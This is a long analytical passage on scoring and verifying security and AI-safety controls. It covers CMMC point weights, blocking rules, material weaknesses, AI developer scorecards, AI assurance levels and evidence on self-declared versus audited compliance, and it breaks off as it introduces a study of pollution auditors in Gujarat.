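Companies that hold sensitive but unclassified information for the US Department of Defense must protect it according to the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Under the department's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a company starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet. The department has since adopted the same deductions for Level 2 of its three-level Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (eCFR, *CMMC Scoring Methodology*).

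| Points lost | Likely effect of not meeting the requirement | Example | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network or theft of the information | Limit system access to authorised users | 42 |
| 3 | A specific and confined effect | Encrypt sensitive information on mobile devices | 14 |
| 1 | A limited or indirect effect | Prevent the reuse of old user identifiers for a set period | 51 |
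| 5 or 3 | Depends on how much the company has done | Multi-factor authentication | 2 |
| No score | Assessors cannot complete the assessment | Have a system security plan | 1 |

A company that had a security plan but met nothing else would lose 313 points and score −203. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* gives the same lowest score, a maximum of 110, and a minimum passing score of 88. Although 88 is 80% of 110, a company with that score has lost only 22 of a possible 313 points, so its weighted score by the formula above would be 93%. If the department's method were applied to 100 controls, starting from 100 points, North would score 90 and South 58.

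Two requirements allow partial credit. The first is multi-factor authentication, which requires users to give a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A company loses three points if it has this only for remote users and administrators, and five if it has it only for ordinary users or for nobody. The department reasons that companies usually start with remote users and administrators because they are few and more critical. The second is encryption. A company loses three points if it encrypts the information with software that lacks the required federal validation, and five if it doesn't encrypt it at all.

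In all other cases, a half-finished control earns no credit. This makes scoring simpler and gives companies a reason to finish, but a company that has nearly completed a control gets the same score for it as one that hasn't begun.

The rules are more lenient about problems that arise later, so a company can score 110 despite known weaknesses. A requirement counts as met if it doesn't apply to the company, or if the security plan describes a lasting exception, such as a specialised machine that can't run the required software. It also counts as met if the company is making progress on a plan to fix a temporary deficiency. The Department of Defense gives the example of a software patch that invalidates the encryption's federal validation. The department sets no standard time limit for such deficiencies.

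### When one failure blocks a pass

In a weighted score, a company can make up for a failure with successes elsewhere. Suppose a third developer, West, meets every control except a critical one, the output filter for pathogen instructions. West loses five of 200 points and scores 97.5%, which is higher than North's score. A customer worried about pathogens would probably still prefer North.

A blocking rule deals with this by denying a pass to any company that fails a critical control, whatever its score. North would pass under this rule, but West and South would not. South could pass by repairing its six critical controls, which would raise its score to 188 points, or 94%.

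CMMC combines a minimum score with rules about which requirements a company can postpone. Under the conditions in the eCFR, a company can get a conditional Level 2 status with some requirements unmet if it scores at least 88. Each postponed requirement must be worth only one point, except that a company that already encrypts its information may postpone getting the encryption validated. The company can't postpone the system security plan or five of the one-point requirements, which include escorting visitors and keeping physical access logs.

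Together, these conditions make 63 of the 110 requirements blocking, plus encryption if the company has none. A company whose only failure is not limiting system access to authorised users scores 105 and gets no status. One that misses 22 of the postponable one-point requirements scores 88 and gets a conditional status. It then has 180 days to fix the gaps and confirm the repairs in a further assessment, or the status expires. During that time, *Subpart 204.75* of the department's procurement rules allows companies with conditional status to receive contracts.

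The other two levels use simpler scoring. Level 1 allows no gaps. At Level 3, every requirement is worth one point because a company must have a perfect Level 2 score to begin the assessment. Equal weights are easier to defend here, since the company has already dealt with the most basic dangers. The 80% minimum still applies to conditional status, and a company must meet seven of the requirements before receiving it.

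Law360's *How DOD Can Improve Flexibility Under Proposed Cyber Rule* objected that companies could postpone only the easiest requirements, not the harder and perhaps costlier ones worth three or five points. The limit remains in the current rule and may well keep out some companies that are honestly working on a difficult repair. But the difficulty of a repair doesn't reduce the harm the gap can cause in the meantime. The Defense Department could give these companies more time before a contract starts, so that they finish the repair before handling sensitive information.

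Blocking rules also make assessors' mistakes more serious. Suppose a company meets all ten critical controls, but each has a 5% chance of being wrongly marked as failed. If the mistakes are independent, the company has a 40% chance of at least one wrong mark, which would stop it from passing. In a weighted score, one such mistake would lower its score by 2.5 percentage points. A scheme with blocking rules therefore needs careful assessment of the blocking controls and a way to appeal.

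### Material weaknesses

Financial auditors have a blocking rule too, but they decide how serious a failure is after finding it. PCAOB's *AS 2201* covers audits of the controls that keep a company's financial reports accurate. Auditors grade each deficiency by how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be.

| Grade | Meaning | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
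| Deficiency | A control doesn't allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements in time | Tells management in writing |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those overseeing financial reporting to know about | Also tells the audit committee in writing |
| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material misstatement | Also gives an adverse opinion on the company's controls |

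Roughly, a misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to a reasonable investor. If a company's controls have even one material weakness, they "cannot be considered effective", however well the rest work.

The auditor doesn't have to express the likelihood as a percentage, and a misstatement doesn't have to have occurred. The same approach would suit South's emergency account, which let one person export model weights without a second approval. Even if nobody has misused the account, there is a reasonable possibility that someone could, and the loss would be serious.

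Auditors also consider how deficiencies combine. Suppose South's export log leaves out the backup store. An assessor might consider this a moderate problem, since it gives nobody access. The emergency account might seem tolerable as long as every export leaves a record. But if that account can reach the backup store, one person could take the weights without leaving a record. A weighted score would subtract the same points for the two failures whether or not they combined.

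The auditor must also consider compensating controls, which are other controls that cover the same gap. If South had an alarm that stopped any large transfer until a second person approved it, the emergency account would be much less dangerous. But the alarm would not help if it stopped only transfers above two terabytes and the weights took up one. Compensating controls differ from offsetting in a weighted score, where the points can come from controls that do nothing about the risk.

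Controls can have less severe deficiencies even when an audit opinion reports no material weaknesses. Auditors don't have to look for these deficiencies, and the PCAOB tells them not to issue a report stating that they noted none.

The main obstacle to using this approach for AI is deciding what counts as "material". Financial auditors know roughly how large an error has to be before investors care, but AI auditors have no agreed threshold for harmful answers or stolen weights. Without one, the same grade could mean different things at two companies.

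### How scorecards of AI developers set their weights

Several groups publish scores for AI developers' safety practices, and each weights its criteria differently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine companies in the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the published safety plans of 12 companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government, such as protecting model weights.

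| What the scorecard covers | Items scored | Weights within each group | Weights between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices of nine companies | 37 indicators in six domains | Each reviewer decides | Equal |
| Safety frameworks of 12 companies | 65 criteria in four dimensions | Published weights based on the researchers' judgement | Equal |
| White House commitments of 16 companies | 30 yes-or-no indicators under eight commitments | Equal | In proportion to the number of indicators |

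For the AI Safety Index, seven experts read the evidence about each company and gave letter grades in the domains that matched their expertise. The Future of Life Institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so that reviewers could emphasise whatever they thought most critical. The institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency across reviewers. One reviewer might base most of a governance grade on whistleblower protection and another on company structure, and a reader couldn't tell because the individual grades are confidential.

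Averaging the six domains equally can also give more weight to indicators in domains that have fewer of them. The existential safety domain has four indicators and the information sharing domain has ten. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator counts for about 4.2% of the overall grade and each information sharing indicator for about 1.7%.

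Wang and colleagues let the number of indicators determine each commitment's weight. They broke the commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording, and judged whether a company satisfied each one from what it had published by the end of 2024. Public reporting produced seven indicators and third-party reporting of weaknesses only two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. The drafters of the commitments probably didn't intend this. A compliance count has the same problem when a framework divides encryption into 21 controls.

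Equal weighting also leaves a lot of room for companies to offset missing controls with others. Meta scored 67% overall despite meeting none of the three indicators for the security of model weights. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for watermarking and related ways to identify AI-made content, but only eight made models that produce audio or images. The other companies with full marks satisfied the indicators because they had nothing to watermark. It might have been better to leave those indicators out of their scores.

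Stelling and colleagues give the most detail about their judgements. They gave higher weights to criteria that seemed more important for managing risk, and published those weights along with a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion. They disclose that SaferAI, the organisation where they did the work, had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Readers can check whether G42's scores seem generous.

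Scorecards also differ in what they leave out, in effect giving it a weight of zero. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, because they scored only written commitments and Meta's were more explicit in some areas. The AI Safety Index, which also covers research, incidents and company structure, puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Some of that difference may be because both companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments. The narrower ratings are more useful to a customer who wants to know what a company has promised, and the index is more useful for a general picture.

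### Weights that reverse a ranking

Choosing weights always involves judgement, even if they are all equal. One response is sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the result with other reasonable weights to see what changes.

Changing the weights can change the ranking. In the ratings of safety frameworks, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point when all four dimensions have equal weight. Anthropic does better on treating risks and on governance, and OpenAI does better on identifying and analysing risks. A reader could reasonably argue that identifying and analysing risks should count for more, because a company can't treat a risk it has missed. If those two dimensions get 30% each and the others 20% each, OpenAI leads.

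| Scorecard | Original weights | Alternative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Each dimension 25%: Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33% | Identification and analysis 30% each, treatment and governance 20% each: OpenAI 32.6%, Anthropic 32.1% |
| White House commitments | Each indicator equal: Google 77%, Microsoft 73% | Each commitment equal: Microsoft 74%, Google 72% |

The first reversal is narrow and relies on published scores already rounded to whole numbers. With weights of 35% and 15%, OpenAI's lead grows to two percentage points. One could equally argue for giving governance more weight, because companies may not keep their other promises without it. That weighting would increase Anthropic's lead.

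For the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues report both a plain count of indicators satisfied and a score that weights every commitment equally. Google leads on the plain count, with 23 indicators to Microsoft's 22. But Microsoft satisfied both indicators for third-party reporting and Google only one, a difference of half a commitment, while Google's extra indicator for public reporting is only a seventh of one. Microsoft's advantages are therefore worth more when every commitment counts equally.

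Other results hold under any set of weights. In the framework ratings, Cohere scored between 5% and 12% in every dimension, while Anthropic's lowest score was 21% and OpenAI's was 28%, so no weighting could put Cohere ahead of either. Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index is also fairly secure. It leads in five of the six domains, and OpenAI leads in risk assessment by so little that both have a C+ there. If the other five domains kept equal weights, risk assessment would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first.

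A publisher could therefore say which parts of a ranking hold under every reasonable set of weights and treat the remaining positions as ties. Wang and colleagues released every score, so outsiders can do the same.

### Grades treated as quantities

Severity grades are ordinal, so they have an order but no fixed distance between them. A critical failure is worse than a minor one, but the grades don't specify how much worse. The Defense Department has published reasons for placing the control that limits access to authorised users in a higher group than the one that prevents the reuse of identifiers, but those reasons don't establish that one failure of the first kind is as bad as five of the second.

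Letter grades have the same problem. The AI Safety Index converts them to the US grade-point scale, on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Most neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but an F is 0.7 below a D−. Suppose one company gets a B+ and an F in two domains, and another gets a C− in both. The second company leads, with an average of 1.70 against 1.65. If an F were worth 0.3, in line with the other steps, the first company would lead with 1.80, even though the reviewers' opinions of both companies had not changed.

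Converting averages back to letters can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's average of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the index gives the company a C in its table and a C+ in its text. xAI's 0.65 is an F, while Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is a D−. The numbers are a better guide than the letters, though the 0.01 difference between Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai is too small to mean much.

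The percentages in the framework ratings are partly ordinal too. A criterion gets 10% if the framework merely acknowledges it, 25% if it addresses it partially and 50% if it does so moderately. A company therefore gains 25 points on a criterion by going from "partially" to "moderately", but 10 points by going from no mention to a bare acknowledgement. The scale seems sensible, but an overall score of 34% doesn't mean that a company has dealt with 34% of its risk.

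We can make some comparisons by ranking controls by severity, without choosing numerical weights. North and South each fail ten controls, and we can pair their failures so that South's is the more severe in every pair. South therefore scores lower under any weights that rise with severity, although the size of the gap depends heavily on the weights chosen.

| Weights for critical, important and minor controls | North | South |
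|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5, 3, 1 | 95% | 79% |
| 10, 3, 1 | 96% | 71% |
| 100, 10, 1 | 99% | 53% |

A customer can be confident that South's failures are worse than North's, but the 16-point difference depends on the choice of 5, 3 and 1 as weights.

### Controls that depend on each other

Adding up points does not account for how the failure of one control can weaken others. The Department of Defense notes that failure to limit system access to authorised users makes all the other access control requirements ineffective. Those 21 requirements are worth 49 points in total. A company that fails only the requirement to limit access loses five points and scores 105, but it would score 56 if the controls the department considers ineffective were also treated as failed.

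The department gives many of its basic requirements the highest weight, five points, partly for this reason, but that greatly understates the effect. The CMMC blocking rule reflects it better, since a company that doesn't meet this requirement gets no status.

Fixed weights can overvalue controls that duplicate each other. A developer gets full points for a second output filter even if it misses almost the same requests as the first. No fixed weight can be right for the second filter, because its value depends on the first. Scorers can reduce the problem by testing how well all the controls against a given risk work together, then giving them a single score.

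### Fixing what scores best

Once a score affects contracts or reputation, companies have a reason to earn points with the least effort. Suppose a developer can repair one critical control in 30 days or ten minor ones in 20 days. If the critical control has a weight of 5 and each minor one has a weight of 1, the minor repairs earn twice as many points in less time. By choosing them, the developer would raise its score by five percentage points while leaving the critical control broken.

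Paperwork is often the easiest way to raise a score. Under the 2020 methodology, a company loses three points if it has no plan of action for its unmet requirements. It can regain them by writing the plans, which are useful but protect nothing until someone carries them out. Encrypting the sensitive information on its mobile devices would also gain the company three points.

Public scorecards can have a similar effect. Stelling and colleagues warn that their ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although the company's framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Since they score only what a framework commits a company to, a company can earn points for a commitment it breaks. Wang and colleagues rely on companies'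 own disclosures, so a company can raise its score by publishing more about what it already does, which benefits the public but doesn't make the company's models safer.

Blocking rules remove some of the incentive to collect easy points. A contractor with a five-point gap can't reach even conditional status by fixing one-point gaps, so it might as well fix the five-point gap first. But the rules also give companies a reason to argue about labels. If a company loses its certificate for a "critical" failure but only three points for an "important" one, it will want the assessor to call the failure important.

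The best protection against lenient labels is to settle them before the assessment, as CMMC does. Every contractor can look up what a requirement is worth, and nobody can negotiate the value after failing. But a fixed list can't account for circumstances, so a company with one small office loses the same points for a missing control as one with 40 factories. Financial auditors grade each deficiency after finding it, which lets them consider circumstances but also lets the client press for a milder grade. Severity levels that companies define for themselves, as under AIUC-1, provide the least protection. A customer who sees "no critical failures" in a report on an AI agent should ask who defined "critical" and whether they did so before the tests.

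## Self-declared and independently verified status

Severity weights change how much each status counts, but they can't correct a false status. If North's output filter doesn't work, North's score includes five points it shouldn't have. To judge a status, readers need to know who determined it, how, and from what evidence.

### From an unsupported statement to a full audit

Suppose North claims that nobody can export its model weights without approval from two people. There are five common levels of support for such a claim.

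| Step | What it adds | Errors it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | A claim that someone could later prove false | Any error |
| Documented self-assessment | A specific requirement, an answer and the evidence for it | The team's blind spots, and wishful or dishonest answers |
| Internal audit | A check by employees who don't operate the control | Mistaken assumptions that the whole company shares, and findings that managers ignore |
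| Limited outside review | Questions and light checks by people from outside the company | Rare failures, and false information that looks plausible |
| Full outside audit | Tests, and evidence that outsiders obtain for themselves | Systems outside the scope, skilled deception and the auditors' own mistakes |

At the first step, North states on its website that it has strict access controls. A self-assessment takes more work, because someone has to look up the rule, list where North stores weights and attach evidence. That work may reveal a store without the control. But if the security team has forgotten last spring's backup, the list will omit it and the team will report in good faith that the control covers every store.

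North's internal auditors might find the backup by going through the company's storage bills. They don't operate the control, so they have less reason to defend it, and they can see nearly everything. But they work for North, and the managers who receive their report may decide not to act on it or tell anyone outside.

Outside reviewers who spend three days on interviews and policy documents would probably miss the backup, because neither the staff nor the documents mention it. In a full audit, the auditors would get a list of data stores directly from North's cloud provider and try to copy a dummy file from each one. They could still miss a copy on a hard disk in somebody's desk.

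An internal audit doesn't make a status independently verified, because the auditors work for the company. It may still produce better evidence than an outside review, since independence doesn't determine how deeply a reviewer examines a control. For example, internal auditors with six months of export logs could learn far more about dual authorization than outsiders learn from three days of interviews.

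### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants show the level of assurance by how they word their conclusions. For limited assurance, the accountant gives a negative conclusion, that nothing came to their attention to suggest that North's claim is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is higher but still short of certainty, the accountant gives a positive opinion that North's claim is correct in all material respects.

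A negative conclusion can be true even if the accountant did little work. If 5% of North's exports lack a second approval, an accountant who checks five random exports has a 77% chance of finding nothing wrong, compared with 5% for one who checks 59.

Brundage and colleagues make a similar change of wording in the sample conclusions for their AI Assurance Levels (AALs), four proposed grades of confidence for audits of frontier AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the next, they "confirmed" that the company followed its release procedure, a conclusion that, unlike the first, requires them to have seen the procedure at work.

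### The levels of STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance offers six kinds of listing in its STAR for AI programme, two at Level 1 and four at Level 2.

| Listing | Who does the assessment | What they assess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | The company | Its own controls, by questionnaire |
| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | The company, and software that scores its answers | Its own controls, then the quality of its answers |
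| Level 2, ISO/IEC 27001 route | A certification body | The management of information security, plus the AI Controls Matrix |
| Level 2, ISO/IEC 42001 route | A certification body | The management of AI, plus the matrix |
| Level 2, combined route | A certification body | Both management systems, plus the matrix |
| Level 2, SOC 2 route | An accountant | SOC 2 criteria, plus the matrix |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (October 2026) requires the auditor who carried out the certification audit to make the submission. This makes it harder for a company to list a certificate that the auditor wouldn't recognise. Many suppliers already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and the Alliance lets them extend it to AI without also getting one for ISO/IEC 42001.

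Level 2 was less demanding when it began. In November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The certificate required an outside auditor to examine how the company managed AI, but no outsider had to examine the matrix's controls one by one. At the launch, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach Level 2. Level 2 listings from November 2025 and December 2026 can therefore reflect different amounts of outside review.

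Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk had submitted to STAR for AI. "Submitted" could mean a self-assessment or a certificate, so a buyer would need to look up each company's level and route to know which.

### Can software verify a company's own answers?

Valid-AI-ted is hard to classify because it involves an outside organisation but no outside evidence about the controls. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it for cloud providers in June 2025 and extended it to AI that November. A language model grades each answer in a company's self-assessment against the Alliance's guidance. The company receives a private score for each question and domain, and a public badge if it passes. Alliance members can submit as often as they like, and other companies can revise and resubmit up to ten times.

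Reavis (2025), in *Valid-AI-ted*, says that the score reflects the completeness and quality of the answers, so this does verify something about them. If North writes only "Yes, we control access to weights", the software can flag that North hasn't explained who approves exports or how it protects backups. That might prompt the security team to look for backups and find the forgotten one. Customers also get clearer answers, and the software grades everyone by the same method. Human reviewers would find that difficult across the more than 4,000 assessments that Reavis counted in the registry.

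But the software can't check whether the answers are true. If North replies that two people must approve every export, including exports from backups, that counts as a good answer even if the backup store has no such control.

Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. Suppose 70 of 100 companies actually require two approvals for every export. If nearly all 100 learn from the feedback how to describe the control well, perhaps 95% of the 70 eventually pass, along with 90% of the other 30. Then 71% of the companies with badges would have the control, compared with 70% of all 100. Results from first attempts could be more informative. If 80% of the companies with the control passed the first time and only 40% of the others did, 82% of the first-time passers would have it. The Alliance could make the badge more useful by publishing the number of attempts beside it.

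A status that software has scored in this way should therefore stay self-declared, with a note that the answer passed an automated quality check. The Alliance's announcement called the tool "AI-assisted auditing", which overstates what the tool does.

Software could verify some controls if it had better evidence. Reavis wants the registry to draw continuously on configuration settings, audit logs and monitoring feeds. A program that checked South's export log directly could produce an independently verified status if an outside party ran it and had confirmed that the log was complete.

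### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed the AALs for audits of whole companies, because a careful test of one model can miss a riskier model elsewhere in the same company. Each row of the table adds to the access in the rows above it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an interface, with the option to turn off filters; an organisation chart; written statements by the company | The auditors' own tests for dangerous capabilities; brief adversarial testing; interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
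| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety cases; past incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests; longer adversarial testing; comparing policies with actual decisions | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
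| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; facilities and staff at short notice | Hardware checks; several independent teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

AAL-1 can reveal dangerous capabilities that appear in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. AAL-2 can also reveal sloppy practice and favourable results the company picked from a larger set. Its auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers use, so a company can't send them a safer version without risking discovery.

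The levels differ most in how far auditors trust the company. Suppose North's researchers use a version of its main model that has no safeguards, and North doesn't want to tell the auditors. At AAL-1, the auditors test the public system and largely accept North's statements about the rest. At AAL-2, they might notice this version in the computing records or hear about it in an interview, but they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that North isn't actively deceiving them.

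At AAL-3, every model is in scope and the auditors can account for major uses of computing power. North would probably have to corrupt the monitoring itself to hide a large system. AAL-4 is meant to detect even that. Brundage and colleagues say it can find small hidden training runs and systems with their safeguards removed. AAL-4 could still miss an entirely new way to evade the checks.

The same authors estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count AAL-1 as an audit. That seems right, since AAL-1's conclusions depend so heavily on the company's own statements.

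No published audit from 2026 appears to have a stated AAL, so it isn't possible to list the level each developer reached. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) likens AAL-1 to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. Brundage founded the institute, AVERI, to promote independent safety audits, and wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it planned pilots. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit.

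KPMG's AIUC-1 certificate doesn't fill the gap either, because it covers one agent rather than a developer. To assign an AAL to an existing evaluation, a reader would need to know how long it took, what the evaluators could see and which of the company's statements they tested. The early 2027 date for AAL-3 looks optimistic because there is no public AAL-2 audit. An AAL-3 engagement is also meant to last several years, so it could only start by then.

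### How self-declared and verified statuses differ in practice

The best evidence on the gap between self-declared and independently verified compliance comes from US defence contractors. They have had to protect sensitive information under the same 110 requirements for years, and for much of that time they could declare their own compliance.

The Department of Defense attaches a confidence level to each contractor's score. A self-assessment gets "Low" confidence because the contractor generated the score. A score gets "medium" confidence if the department's assessors review the contractor's security plan and discuss it with the contractor, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center*. In Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard*, assessor Nick DelRosso said the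 aim was to make sure that a company was "likely complying based on what you are saying". For "high" confidence, officials also inspect the systems and have the contractor demonstrate its controls, according to the National Law Review. A score of 100 can therefore have low, medium or high confidence.

In *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019), the DoD Office of Inspector General selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen were unsuitable to assess, mostly for reasons such as an expired contract or a contract without sensitive information. The auditors assessed the other nine and found deficiencies in areas such as multi-factor authentication, strong passwords and the repair of known vulnerabilities. The department's contracting offices had no process to verify that contractors had implemented the required controls.

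The auditors examined only nine contractors and didn't choose them statistically. If the nine had been a random sample and all had deficiencies, the result would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 72% of similar contractors had some deficiency. That figure would include contractors with a single minor weakness. Auditors and the department also disagreed about the standard. The inspector general wanted passwords of at least 15 characters, but the office of the department's chief information officer replied that federal rules prohibited it from requiring passwords that long.

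Other assessments also found many failures:

| Source | Who was assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slides from a 2019 industry workshop | Defence companies | None fully compliant; 39% of controls in place on average |
| Defense Contract Management Agency | Companies it assessed over several years | 25% compliant |
| Inspector general, 2022 | Research contractors | Five lacked automated limits on removable media; four left inactive accounts open |

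The workshop figures come from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA, 2019), and 39% is about 43 of the 110 requirements. PubKGroup reported that John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency gave the 25% figure without the number of companies. In the 2022 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General again attributed the problems to contracting officers who hadn't verified compliance.

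These figures are good evidence that a duty to comply, without checks, left many requirements unmet. They do not show that 75% of contractors gave false scores, because some may have openly reported that they met only part of the standard, and the agency may have chosen companies that handled especially sensitive work. To measure false scores properly, researchers would need to record the self-declared statuses of a random sample of contractors and have outsiders check the same controls soon afterwards. None of these figures comes from such a comparison.

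In response to the 2019 audit, the department created the CMMC certification programme. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes who would check contractors at each level. Level 1 needs only a self-assessment. At Level 2, companies with sensitive defence information would need an assessment by an accredited outside assessor every three years, and others could assess themselves. Level 3 needs a government assessment. Outside assessors also need checking, and a January 2025 audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General found no process to verify that only qualified organisations were authorised to do assessments.

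In July 2026, the department suspended the phase that would have required outside assessments, four months before it was due to begin. The department said the assessments would have cost companies too much, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Law360's *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* reports that a task force is to propose a replacement for what the department's memorandum calls "prohibitive, third-party compliance models". Contractors still have to assess themselves.

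Cost is a serious concern for small manufacturers, but contractors themselves have doubts about self-assessment. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. In a year, their average self-assessed score rose from 33 to 51 out of a possible 110, while the share who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65%. Contractors may have become less careful, or they may have learned enough about the requirements to notice their earlier mistakes. The survey doesn't show which, because nobody checked the scores.

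A company's confidence in its own controls is a poor substitute for an independent check. In another survey, reported by MeriTalk, 96% of contractors were confident that their self-declared score would survive a review, but only 60% had a current score on file, so at least 36% were confident without one. MeriTalk also reported that 63% of surveyed contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on their first attempt, and nearly all had paid for help to prepare. Companies tend to book an assessment when they expect to pass, so the remaining 37% suggests that even well-prepared companies often misjudge their own controls.

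### What the law requires outsiders to check

As of December 2026, the law requires much less outside verification of frontier AI developers than an AAL-2 audit would provide. The strongest commitment is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, commit to testing those models internally and having qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

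This commitment concerns tests of models, not an audit of the whole company. Fortune reports that some people read the Act and the code as implying a need for independent auditors. For most high-risk uses of AI, the Act lets the provider carry out the required "conformity assessment" itself, although Fortune says that high-risk uses, such as loans and social benefits, require an external one.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason to be careful with their self-declared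 statuses, but it sets no minimum amount of outside checking.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes a similar approach but doesn't apply until January 1, 2027. Even then, it will not require a full outside audit. Customers who want a frontier developer's controls independently verified have to ask for this in their contracts.

### Keeping the verifier separate from the result

A record of controls should have separate fields for the status, the person or organisation that determined it, the method and the evidence. A single column labelled "verified" would hide most of the differences between these four entries for North and South:

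| Control | Status | Verifier | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North: output filter | Met | None; North's safety team declared it | Test with 1,000 dangerous requests | Results in which the filter blocked 15 of 20 harmful answers |
| North: dual authorization | Met | None; North's security team declared it | Questionnaire, with software scoring the answer | North's written answer |
| South: dual authorization | Not met | Outside assessor | Examination, interviews and a test | The emergency account copied a dummy file with one approval |
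| South: clean desk policy | Met | Outside assessor | Interview | The office manager's description |

North's first status is self-declared, but the evidence for it is fairly detailed, and a biologist could use it to argue that 15 out of 20 isn't good enough. Its second status is also self-declared and has almost no evidence. South's clean desk policy has an outside verifier and weak evidence, which is probably all such a control needs. If the record listed only the status and the verifier, the two North entries would look the same.

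The distinction also matters when an auditor checks only some controls. After the random recheck of 30 of North's 90 passes, 24 controls are independently verified as met and six as not met. The other 60 are still self-declared. The auditor can estimate how many of those 60 are met, but the estimate doesn't verify any particular one. North therefore shouldn't relabel all 90 as "audited".

The record should also keep the auditee's original status when an outside assessor reaches a different one. If the assessor replaces North's six false passes with failures and deletes the old entries, nobody can later calculate that 20% of the checked passes were wrong. The Defense Department's contractor records included some of the necessary details. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), contractors were to name the version of the standard and the organisation that made the assessment, but the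 department collected only summary scores. If it had recorded the status of each requirement before and after an outside check, it could have found which controls contractors most often overstate and sent assessors to check those first.

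## Auditor independence and failures of verification

An outside auditor determined South's statuses, so customers have more reason to believe them than North's. But South may have chosen and paid the auditor, decided what it could see, and supplied most of the records it read. Each of these would give South some influence over the result, even if the auditor is competent and honest.

A company can get a clean report on a flawed control by choosing its auditor, without anyone lying. Suppose three honest auditors each have an independent 30% chance of overlooking South's emergency account. If South asks all three for a preliminary opinion and hires the one with the most favourable, it has a 66% chance of a clean report on that control. Its customers never hear from the auditors it turned away.

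The auditor is under financial pressure too. If it reports the emergency account, it may lose next year's fee, and other clients may learn that it is strict. South can also forbid tests of emergency accounts, and the auditor can still truthfully report that every tested account needed two approvals. A careful auditor would disclose the restriction or refuse to give an opinion, but South could then look for a less careful one.

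### The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on these pressures comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator.

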